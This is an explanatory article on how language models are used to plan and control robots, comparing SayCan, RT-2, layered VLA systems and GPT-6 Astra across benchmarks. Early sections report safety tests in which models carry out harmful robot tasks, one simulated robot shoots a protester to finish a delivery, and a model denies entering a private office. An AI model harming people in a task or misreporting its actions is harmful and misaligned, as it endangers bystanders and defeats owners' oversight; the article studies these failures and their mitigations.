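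Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and warn that the rates don't reflect how often these would happen in the real world. With 100 runs, the knife result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 22% to 40%. Even 22% is far from "nearly always harmless", so chance doesn't explain the gap between text and robot in these scenarios.

One likely reason for the gap is that the written version already singles out the two facts that matter, the toddler and the knife. On camera, the knife may be a thin grey shape among other things on a counter, and the toddler may be in another room until the last few seconds.

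A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model acts safely 99% of the time when it recognises a danger, and never when it doesn't. In text it recognises the danger every time, so it does harm in 1% of cases. If it recognises only 70% of the dangers through a camera, it acts safely in 0.70 × 0.99 = 69% of cases and does harm in 31%. Its values are the same in both tests. (These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic, and don't explain Haiku's score.)

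Dividing the job into small steps can also hide the danger. Picking up a knife, driving to the living room, lowering the arm and opening the gripper are each fine alone, but together they leave a knife in the living room. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that steps that are safe one at a time can add up to something unsafe. They also argue that small errors in perception grow as they pass from one part of the robot to the next, because the parts rarely pass on estimates of their uncertainty.

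Better rules don't help when the robot misreads the scene. If its software labels a knife as a spoon, the rule about knives will still count as satisfied while the robot carries the knife to a toddler. KnowNo has the robot ask a person when it is unsure, but this fails for the same reason, because the robot won't ask if its model is confident that the knife is a spoon.

Checking for objects with a separate sensor or detector would help more. If the planner misses 30% of knives and an independent detector also misses 30%, both miss only 9%. A safety check that uses the planner's own list of objects repeats the planner's mistakes, so 30% of knives are still missed.

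### When the model has understood

If a model recognizes that the robot entered the private office, or might have, but denies it, misreading the scene can't fully explain the denial. The model could have answered honestly, and sharper cameras would not change that. The lower layer can help modestly, because a navigation stack already tracks the robot's position. An owner can check the position log to find out whether the robot entered the office, without asking the model.

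Models also carry out harmful requests that are clear. In RoboHarm, a benchmark that Robocurve published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots and were given five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task.

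The attempt rate in Downing's (2026) *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* doesn't quite match the refusal rate. If every refusal had ended a trial, the robots could have attempted at most 93% of the tasks. Some models may have refused in words and then moved anyway, or the two counts may cover different things.

One task, stabbing a baby doll, is hard to interpret because a model that recognised the doll as a doll had less reason to refuse than the headline suggests. That reasoning doesn't apply to another of the tasks, mixing bleach with other chemicals.

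Models differ greatly in how often they choose harmful actions. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had five models control a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun, and instructed them only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In a different scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot at a man who was assaulting a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

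A distance limit would not have protected the protester, since a robot can fire from across the street. But whoever builds the lower layer decides which skills exist, and a planner can't use a gun that the robot doesn't have. A delivery company loses nothing by leaving out the gun, but leaving out other skills can make a robot less useful. A kitchen robot that can't pick up knives is safer around toddlers, but it can't chop carrots.

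## Have robot models trained end to end replaced the split?

In July 2023, Google DeepMind announced RT-2, a model that turns a camera image and a request directly into motions, without a skill list or an affordance score. This is called end-to-end control because one neural network handles everything from image to motion. Without a skill list, a delivery company can't restrict a robot by leaving a gun off the list. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that the models behind most newer general-purpose robots follow RT-2's basic design. However, many of those robots again have a planner on top of the model.

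### Motions written as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected in *RT-2* that when a language model chooses the next action, as in systems like SayCan, the controllers that carry it out don't benefit from the model's knowledge. They therefore trained a vision-language model to output motions in the same way it outputs words.

Each command consists of eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its angle, and the last sets how far it opens. Each number except the first can take 256 values.

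In one example, a person says "I'm hungry" and the model outputs 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. Suppose the position levels are evenly spaced from −10 to +10 centimetres (a made-up range). Each level is then about 0.08 centimetres wide, and 128, 124 and 136 move the gripper by roughly 0, −0.3 and +0.7 centimetres along the three axes. After this movement, the model receives a new image and outputs eight more numbers.

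The team started with two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and trained them on robot demonstrations mixed with the original web data. Models trained on this mixture generalised better than those trained on robot data alone, probably because they kept more of what they had learned from the web. A 5-billion-parameter version without the web training did very poorly.

Like SayCan, RT-2 restricts the language model's output. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software allows only numbers that encode valid motions, so the model can't reply in ordinary text, for example by apologizing when a user reports a spilled drink. But this restricts only the form of the answer, and a valid command can still push a cup off the counter.

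### What the single model gained

SayCan's planner could pass the low-level controllers one of at most 551 skill names. RT-2 chooses among 256⁷ motions, or about 72 quadrillion, many times during a single task. The original request stays in RT-2's input throughout the task, so any detail of the request can affect the motion.

RT-2 picked the right bag when asked to pick up the one that was about to fall off the table. A skill called "pick up the bag" doesn't specify which bag. In another test, which Lee describes, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she wasn't in its robot data.

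Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials to evaluate RT-2. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as RT-1, Google's earlier robot model, which had only 35 million parameters. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. On tasks that needed knowledge missing from the robot data, such as recognising a number or a person with glasses, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often.

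The largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as RT-1, but it did almost no better on familiar tasks. Brohan and colleagues found that the web training helped the robot work out which object to move and where, but didn't teach it any new motions. The software no longer contains a list of skills, but the robot is still limited to the motions people have demonstrated. It can't wipe a table, for example, if nobody has shown it how.

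### What it cost

The demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months to collect. Lee puts the total at more than 130,000, about twice the 68,000 behind SayCan's learned skills. (Some general-purpose models can now control a robot without any robot training, but that was not an option in 2023.)

Speed was another problem. Google's robots couldn't run a model this large on board, so RT-2 ran in a data centre and sent its commands over the network. The largest version produced one to three commands a second and the 5-billion-parameter version about five. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 17 to 50 centimetres between commands from the larger model, so it has to move slowly or in short steps. If moving a can takes 30 commands, the robot needs 15 seconds at two commands a second.

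Even RT-2 didn't remove the lowest layer of control. It outputs numbers that specify where the gripper should go, and other software still has to turn them into joint angles and motor currents.

With SayCan, engineers could improve the plans just by swapping in a better language model. That no longer works with RT-2, where the same network handles language and motion, so a better language model has to learn the motions as well.

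The plan also became harder to inspect. Someone reading SayCan's output can see that the robot is about to fetch an apple instead of a sponge, but few people would notice that from a row of eight numbers.

Brohan and colleagues tried to recover some of this by training one version to write a short plan before each command. For "I'm hungry", it wrote "pick rxbar chocolate" and then the numbers. For "Bring me a drink", it planned to pick up a 7up can. This version seemed to handle more complicated requests, although the team gives examples but no success rates. The plans resemble SayCan's skill names, except that the same model writes the plan and carries it out.

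Most of RT-2's test instructions required one short action, so they provide little evidence about requests with eight steps, where SayCan relied most on its planner.

### A text layer returns

Karol Hausman, who worked on both SayCan and RT-2, later left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence. In 2025 the company published two systems that again use words as an intermediate step between the request and the robot's motion.

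Hi Robot uses two models. The upper one takes in the camera images and the person's request, and writes a short command, such as one to pick up a slice of bread. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns that command into motion. The upper model runs again about once a second or whenever the person speaks, so someone can interrupt with "that's not trash". In Physical Intelligence's tests, the robot followed instructions less well when the upper model was removed or replaced with GPT-4o.

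In π0.5, one model does both jobs. It first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces about a second of motion to carry it out. When Physical Intelligence tested whether writing the subtask mattered, the complete model did best, and a version that learned to predict subtasks in training but did not write them while working came second. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning how tasks divide into steps, and a smaller part came from dividing them while the robot moved.

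That result raises doubts about the need for a separate planner. If a model can learn the structure of a task during training, the text layer may mainly help people understand and correct what the robot is doing, at least in homes and on tasks like those used to test the model.

In Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, a slow vision-language model sends a vector rather than words to a small, fast network, which turns it into movements of the upper body. The vector is a list of numbers whose meaning both networks learn in training. It can carry details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact way a bag is folded, but a person can't read or correct it. Helix 02, its successor from January 2026, adds a third network underneath that keeps the whole body balanced.

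| System | What the upper layer passes down | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A short command in words | Upper model about once a second, motions up to 50 times a second |
| π0.5 | A subtask in words, within one model | Motions 50 times a second |
| Helix | A learned vector | Slow model 7 to 9 times a second, fast network 200 |
| Helix 02 | A learned vector, then joint targets | Fast network 200 times a second, balance controller 1,000 |

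These rates resemble those of the layered robots of the 1990s. The slow model still could not run a motor loop, so Figure trained faster networks to work below it. Unlike the earlier robots, Helix 02 uses neural networks for all three layers.

### Google's own two layers

Google DeepMind also went back to two models. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model directs a VLA. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the ER model as a vision-language model that makes detailed plans and can use digital tools. According to *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025), the ER model can call a VLA or any other function a developer provides, so the lower layer can be learned or classical.

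Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* gives the example of asking the robot to sort laundry into whites and colours. The ER model writes the steps in ordinary language and passes them to the VLA. The VLA also writes some readable reasoning of its own before it moves, much as RT-2's planning version did.

The next version followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The upper model, ER 2, chooses the steps, tracks their progress and corrects the plan if a step fails. Inner Monologue added this kind of feedback to SayCan.

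Judging progress requires good timing, for example to stop pouring when a cup is full. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives an accuracy of 91.3% for finding such moments in video, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, that error is about 29 millilitres, which would make a mug overflow only if it were nearly full.

Some Gemini robots have a third layer. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA small enough to run on the robot. The model outputs target joint angles for the arms and hands, and a walking speed and direction for the body. A separate learned policy turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.

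The VLA produces 1.6 seconds of motion at a time and computes the next stretch only after the robot finishes the current one. If somebody moves the cup just after a stretch begins, the arm may keep reaching for the old position for more than a second. The balance controller keeps running, so the robot probably won't fall over, but it can miss the cup.

### A trial on the Mercedes-Benz production line

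Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These percentages are relative gains, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 40% to 80%. (Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, gives them as the success rates themselves, which seems to be a mistake.)

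The gains were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Because sweeping still fails about half the time, a person or another system has to check for rubbish left on the floor.

The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a two-layer system in which the ER model handled the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Their combined success rate was 96%.

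That is far better than SayCan's 60% in a real kitchen, although sorting brackets is a much narrower job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credits a few weeks of extra training and reports only a small drop in performance on the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

It isn't clear how reliable the robot would be over a working day. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. If the 96% success rate is for a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of eight without a mistake only about 72% of the time (0.96⁸). If it is for a whole container, each bracket would have to go right about 99.5% of the time.

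The trial also doesn't show whether the upper layer was necessary, because the published results don't include the VLA working alone. A planner is well suited to tracking which bracket comes next, but on a line with a fixed order, a short conventional program might do it just as well.

### Different controllers under one planner

RoboBRIDGE offers a more direct test because it can run different controllers under the same planner. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBOBRIDGE* that a VLA predicts actions but cannot notice a missed grasp or recover from it, so they built a planner, a perception module and a monitor around the controller.

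The planner, Claude Opus 4.6, turns a request into basic actions such as moving and gripping. About five times a second, the monitor checks whether things are going as expected. If it detects a failure with high confidence, the robot stops, and a second check chooses one of four remedies. The robot can try the action again, work out a new motion, make a new plan, or look at the scene again and then replan. It starts with the least demanding remedy that seems sufficient.

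After each basic action, the software also measures how much the scene has changed since the last plan:

change = largest distance any object has moved + λ × number of objects that appeared or disappeared

The engineer chooses the weight λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 metres, a mug has moved 0.12 metres and a spoon has appeared. The change is 0.12 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.22 metres. With a threshold of 0.15 metres, the robot keeps its general plan, such as picking up the mug and placing it, but recalculates the individual movements. If only the mug had moved, the change would be 0.12 metres and the robot would carry on as before.

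Yoon and colleagues compared the three controllers on five simulated kitchen tasks, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine and turning off a tap. Both VLA versions started from NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. The lightly adapted one trained only a small set of added parameters, while the other was fully trained on the tasks. The third used classical inverse kinematics to reach positions the planner specified.

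| Controller | Alone | With RoboBRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| VLA, lightly adapted | 15.3% | 27.1% |
| VLA, fully trained | 31.9% | 40.0% |
| Classical inverse kinematics | Not tested | 22.1% |

The planner and monitor raised success by 11.8 points for the first VLA and 8.1 for the second. Even though the classical controller needed no demonstrations, it did better than the lightly adapted VLA had done alone.

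Its 22.1% average is too high, however, because it leaves out one of the five tasks, moving an object from a cabinet to a counter, where the classical controller never succeeded. Over all five, its average is 17.7%, only slightly above the 15.3%.

The gains for the VLAs are uncertain too. Nearly all the individual scores are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 runs per task, or 85 for each controller. If so, the gain of 11.8 points is ten extra successes, and the gain of 8.1 points is about seven, which could easily be luck.

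A larger test ran three VLAs on all 24 tasks in the same simulated kitchen. RoboBRIDGE doubled the average success rate, but only from 3.7% to 7.5%. It also lowered success rates on some tasks, and with π0.5 as the controller, the rate for moving an object from a cabinet to a counter fell from 29.4% to 0%. On another set of simulated tasks, the average rose from 35.5% to 39.7%, with the largest gain on the longest tasks, from 10.6% to 20.0%.

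Yoon and colleagues also ran RoboBRIDGE without its monitor, on the 16 tasks that didn't involve picking something up and placing it elsewhere. On its own, GR00T succeeded in 6.2% of runs. Adding the planner raised this only to 6.6%, and adding the monitor as well raised it to 14.7%. With weaker language models as planners, the version without a monitor often did worse than GR00T alone.

Pressing a button is a single short action with hardly anything to plan, so this result doesn't show that planners are useless. It fits the earlier results from DoReMi, where the quality of the checks accounted for most of the difference.

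### What became of the affordance score?

RT-2 produces nothing like SayCan's affordance score. A VLA trained on demonstrations estimates something else:

p(motion | image, instruction)

This is roughly the probability that a person steering the robot would have made that motion, which can differ greatly from the probability that the motion will work. Suppose someone asks for a bag of chips that is locked behind a glass door. In the demonstrations, the people steering the robot always reached for the chips when asked for them, so the VLA may assign a very high probability to a motion that ends with the gripper hitting the glass.

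A model trained end to end still learns something about feasibility, because people mostly demonstrate things the robot can do. In familiar surroundings, the likely motions therefore also tend to work. But this knowledge is spread through the network, so nobody can read off a feasibility score of, say, 0.05 and send the robot to do something else first.

The upper model can take over part of this job. Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2. Among other things, it measures whether the upper model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when uncertain. Parada's announcement doesn't include a score for predicting impossible tasks.

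Unlike SayCan's value functions, a vision-language model can consider the request and the room together, so it could recognise the locked door and suggest finding the key. SayCan could only lower its score for picking up the chips. But the vision-language model judges mostly from pictures and general knowledge, while a value function learns from attempts. A picture may not show that the robot's gripper drops bags of chips one time in three. Text2Motion's language model had a similar problem with a box just out of the arm's reach.

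Other researchers estimate success while the robot is already moving. Yoon and colleagues cite SAFE, a detector trained to recognise when a VLA is failing, and RoboBRIDGE's monitor attaches a confidence to each of its judgments. These estimates resemble SayCan's affordance score, but SayCan calculated its score before the robot acted, so it could prevent a bad grasp that these estimates can only stop halfway.

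The delay matters when a failed attempt can't be undone. Some of RoboBRIDGE's failures left an object where the controller could no longer complete the task, and the robot used up its remaining time on hopeless retries. Yoon and colleagues say a key next step is a check that estimates feasibility, detects when success is unlikely, and switches to another method or stops. SayCan already had a crude way to estimate feasibility in 2022.

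## Do the language models of 2026 still need a separate controller?

In October 2025, language models were still poor at directing even a very simple robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a wheeled robot with no arm to test the planner without a VLA. A classical navigation stack drove the robot, while the language model chose one action at a time, such as driving half a metre, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending somebody a message.

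The robot's job was to pass the butter, and the test split this into six tasks. In the first five, the robot had to find packages near the door, work out which bag held butter, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, wait until that person had taken it, and plan a long route in legs of at most four metres. In the sixth, it had 15 minutes to do the whole job. Each model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the building.

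| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Pick out the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person takes it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short legs | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Whole job | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

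Gemini succeeded 12 times and Claude 11, a difference too small to show that either is better. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for directing robots, averaged 27%. Some of the successes were lucky. Claude scored 60% on route planning, but the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the goal, through walls, and the failed attempts happened to carry the robot round the corner.

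Other failures had little to do with spatial reasoning. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later.

The most worrying failure involved stairs. The robot drove down them until the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels. After that the model avoided stairs, but once it moved closer to photograph some as a warning, misjudged the movement and drove off the edge. The decision to warn people was sensible, and a floor sensor that could stop the wheels would have prevented the fall.

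Every model in this test is now more than a year old, so the scores are a record of 2025.

### Four ways to connect the same model

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on what it has to output. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, tested twelve models with several robot bodies and four kinds of connection:

| Connection | What the model supplies | What runs between its decisions |
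|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Joint forces, or small movements of an arm's gripper | For legs, nothing |
| Written controller | A Python program | The program |
| Self-trained policy | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The policy that results |
| Pretrained policy | Instructions such as a walking speed | A policy that somebody else trained |

Legs are the hardest to control directly. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model worked out each command, because otherwise every robot would have fallen over.

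The pause makes the results more informative because it rules out slow responses as the cause of failure. With all the time it needed, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced but couldn't get it up from the floor. No model got a humanoid up. Faster chips wouldn't fix these failures, because the models were choosing the wrong forces.

Writing a controller avoids the delay, because the program keeps running at full speed after the model has finished writing it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance.

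The models usually did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. On simpler problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly every model scored lower with training, probably because it had to make several decisions that depended on each other, including what to reward. The exception was GPT-5.4 on a pinball-like game that none of the models had seen before.

The researchers didn't pause the simulator for the arm, because it was bolted to a table and wouldn't fall over while it waited. The model moved the gripper a little at a time and received camera images and force-sensor readings after each movement. Other software still turned the gripper's movement into joint movements. On 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, each model made 200 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest.

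Part of the models' trouble was judging distance. Berman and colleagues let them move a cursor across the gripper's camera image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects barely helped, though they contain much the same information. A compass similarly improved every model's results with walking robots.

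When a pretrained walking policy handled balance, the models only had to send speeds and turns, as a person would with a joystick. Mythos Preview had the best score, 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, but mazes and invisible walls remained difficult.

Trials with a real four-legged robot, the type used in Project Fetch, had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small trash can to the left of a crosshair on its camera image and concluded that the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

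### When supervision makes a robot worse

One experiment in *Claude plays robotics* had language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each motion of the arm, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the gripper without MolmoAct, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor.

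Mythos Preview, the strongest model, scored below Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as a supervisor because it more often overrode MolmoAct's proposals when accepting them would have worked.

Berman and colleagues then wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct alone couldn't do. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success on these, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Each model made 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

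Simple arithmetic explains why supervision can help in one case and hurt in the other. Let p be the VLA's own success rate, h the share of its good runs that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failing runs that the supervisor rescues. Then:

success together = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Suppose the supervisor spoils 20% of good runs and rescues 30% of failing ones:

| VLA alone | With supervisor |
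|---|---|
| 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 0% | 30% |

Supervision raises the success rate only if p, the VLA's success rate alone, is below r / (r + h), where r is the share of failures the supervisor repairs and h is the share of good runs it spoils. That threshold is 60% here. A better VLA gives the supervisor fewer failures to repair and more good runs to spoil. This would also explain why RoboBRIDGE's planner and monitor helped, since the VLAs in its main comparison succeeded only 15% to 32% of the time alone.

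A supervisor that could tell the two cases apart would avoid most of the loss. The older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, so they weren't really judging them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 accepted far fewer when MolmoAct was failing. They had to infer from images that it was failing. An estimate of its chance of success, like SayCan's affordance score, would presumably have made this easier.

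### GPT-6 Astra against the robot policies

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two months after the Anthropic study, but didn't present it as a robot model. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes the following week and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good.

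Larger tests soon followed. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and compared it with 40 policies that other teams had trained for robots. At each turn Astra received three camera images and the positions of both arms. It replied with target positions and angles for one or both grippers, and how far to open them. It had no skills such as "pick" or "place" to call.

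The controller underneath was entirely classical. It rejected targets that were out of reach, used inverse kinematics to find joint angles, planned a path and sent the arms 25 commands a second to follow it. After each movement, the software reported how far the gripper had ended up from its target. Episodes were limited to 100 turns and also by the amount of simulated movement, so slow responses did not count against Astra.

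Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials on average, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the robot policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same controller, so the improvement came from the model.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
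| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra won on average but lost three of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and how to score points on it, which the robot policies did not get. The results suggest that Astra interprets requests much better than these policies do but controls the robot less well.

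The results on individual tasks fit that reading. Astra aligned blocks as instructed in 50% of attempts, while every robot policy scored zero. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one. It poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best policy.

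Astra could correct some misunderstandings as it worked. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up scenes that it could already handle and secretly altered the set-up. It still succeeded in six when they mirrored the camera images, and in four when they reversed the coordinate axes. In one of those runs it noted that it had been confusing forward with back, whereas a fixed program with reversed axes would have kept moving the wrong way.

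Showing Astra how to do the task didn't help. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one given as pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with one given in words. One possible reason is that Astra copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, whose safety tests included the toddler and the knife, cite Zhang's study and *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at NVIDIA, as evidence that Astra beat the best VLAs at manipulation. *Astranomy* treats Astra as a "native robot policy", meaning that Astra chooses the motions itself.

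Astra's reported scores range from 22% to 99%, mostly because the tasks and supporting software differ. According to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, Astra reached 66.3% with direct control and 74.8% with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The article also reports that Jim Fan, a robotics director at NVIDIA, said switching a team's existing system to Astra raised all its benchmark scores to about 99% overnight.

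The form of the command also affects performance. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra did worse when it had to give joint angles than when it gave gripper positions. Astra also did better when it could decide how many movements to send at once. Calculating joint angles from a gripper position is a solved problem in geometry, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

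### Is the middle layer still useful?

If Astra can choose gripper positions, a robot may no longer need a VLA between the planner and the joints. The best evidence for leaving out the VLA comes from tasks that depend on memory, such as counting events or tracking a hidden object. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra chose the gripper's movements and succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated episodes (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best learned policy on the public leaderboard.

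A three-layer system with Astra only as the planner scored 79.1% on the same benchmark. The two systems also differed in their software and training, so the comparison can't show whether the middle layers caused the 13-point gap. They could have contributed, because a VLA that acts on short instructions may well lose track of what happened earlier, while Astra can keep its notes.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, also leaves out the VLA, but it goes back to named skills. It gave Astra control of a real Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra can call skills for walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of one. Each skill moves the robot, retries on its own after small errors and returns the result to Astra, which chooses the next skill.

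That is very close to SayCan. The clearest advance is that nobody had to enter the objects' positions. The robot first walks around the kitchen, recording it with cameras and a laser scanner from viewpoints Astra chooses, and Astra builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. When someone asked the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", the medicine was out of sight. Astra found the right drawer in its stored images, and the robot fetched the medicine and also threw away a spoiled carton. These demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does.

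*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a blog post from the AI data supplier Toloka, compares three arrangements on one real two-armed robot. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object in one container. In the harder test, it had to choose the right object out of three and the right container out of two. Each test had 20 scenes.

| What Astra did | Easier test | Harder test |
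|---|---|---|
| Wrote a classical program that finds objects and plans paths | 60% | 30% |
| Chose from fixed motions, using text descriptions | 25% | Not reported |
| Guided the gripper itself from camera images | Not reported | 90% |

The same low-level controller ran throughout, taking positions or speeds for the gripper and moving the joints accordingly. Astra's program was good at finding the right object, but it failed almost every time on odd shapes such as clamps, because the writer of a program has to anticipate every shape.

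The success rates of 90% and 30% are 18 and 6 successes out of 20 scenes, a difference too large to be luck. But 20 scenes is a small sample, so the true rate behind the 90% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The 25% for fixed motions is harder to interpret, because a middle layer can help or hurt depending on how good it is. Ge and colleagues' models did much better with functions for whole motions than without them, but those functions let the models specify details such as where to grip. Toloka's motions were probably too rigid, and a text description may also leave out something a picture shows.

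A humanoid is a harder test because it has to walk and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

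Success rates varied sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A ready-made walking controller presumably kept it balanced, since Berman and colleagues had found in July that no current model could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. The models in this test worked through code, which probably helped on the piano and the abacus, where a program can repeat a precise movement once the model has measured it.

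### Robots as tools

In *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published four days after Astra's release, Isola (2026) argues that robots are becoming tools for general models. A language model can already use a calculator, a search engine or a whole computer. A robot could be another tool, with the model controlling it like a puppeteer.

Isola's argument is mainly about how quickly robot intelligence spreads. At present, engineers fit a separate model to each type of robot, which takes a lot of work. A general model runs in a data centre and isn't tied to one type of robot, so the same model could direct a factory arm or a car. The robot would need no new sensors or chips, only a software update that lets the model read its cameras and send it commands. Every robot with an internet connection could then improve whenever the model does.

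The RoboDojo results give this some support. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Astra and changed nothing below it, the success rate rose from 0.9% to 22.5%. SayCan also improved, though by less, when PaLM replaced FLAN. RT-2 gave up this advantage because it uses a single model for language and control, so the language model can't be replaced without retraining the controller.

Isola concedes that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that slow responses and poor reliability remain problems. He expects engineers to overcome both problems. He also notes that hackers could exploit a link between a cloud model and a robot.

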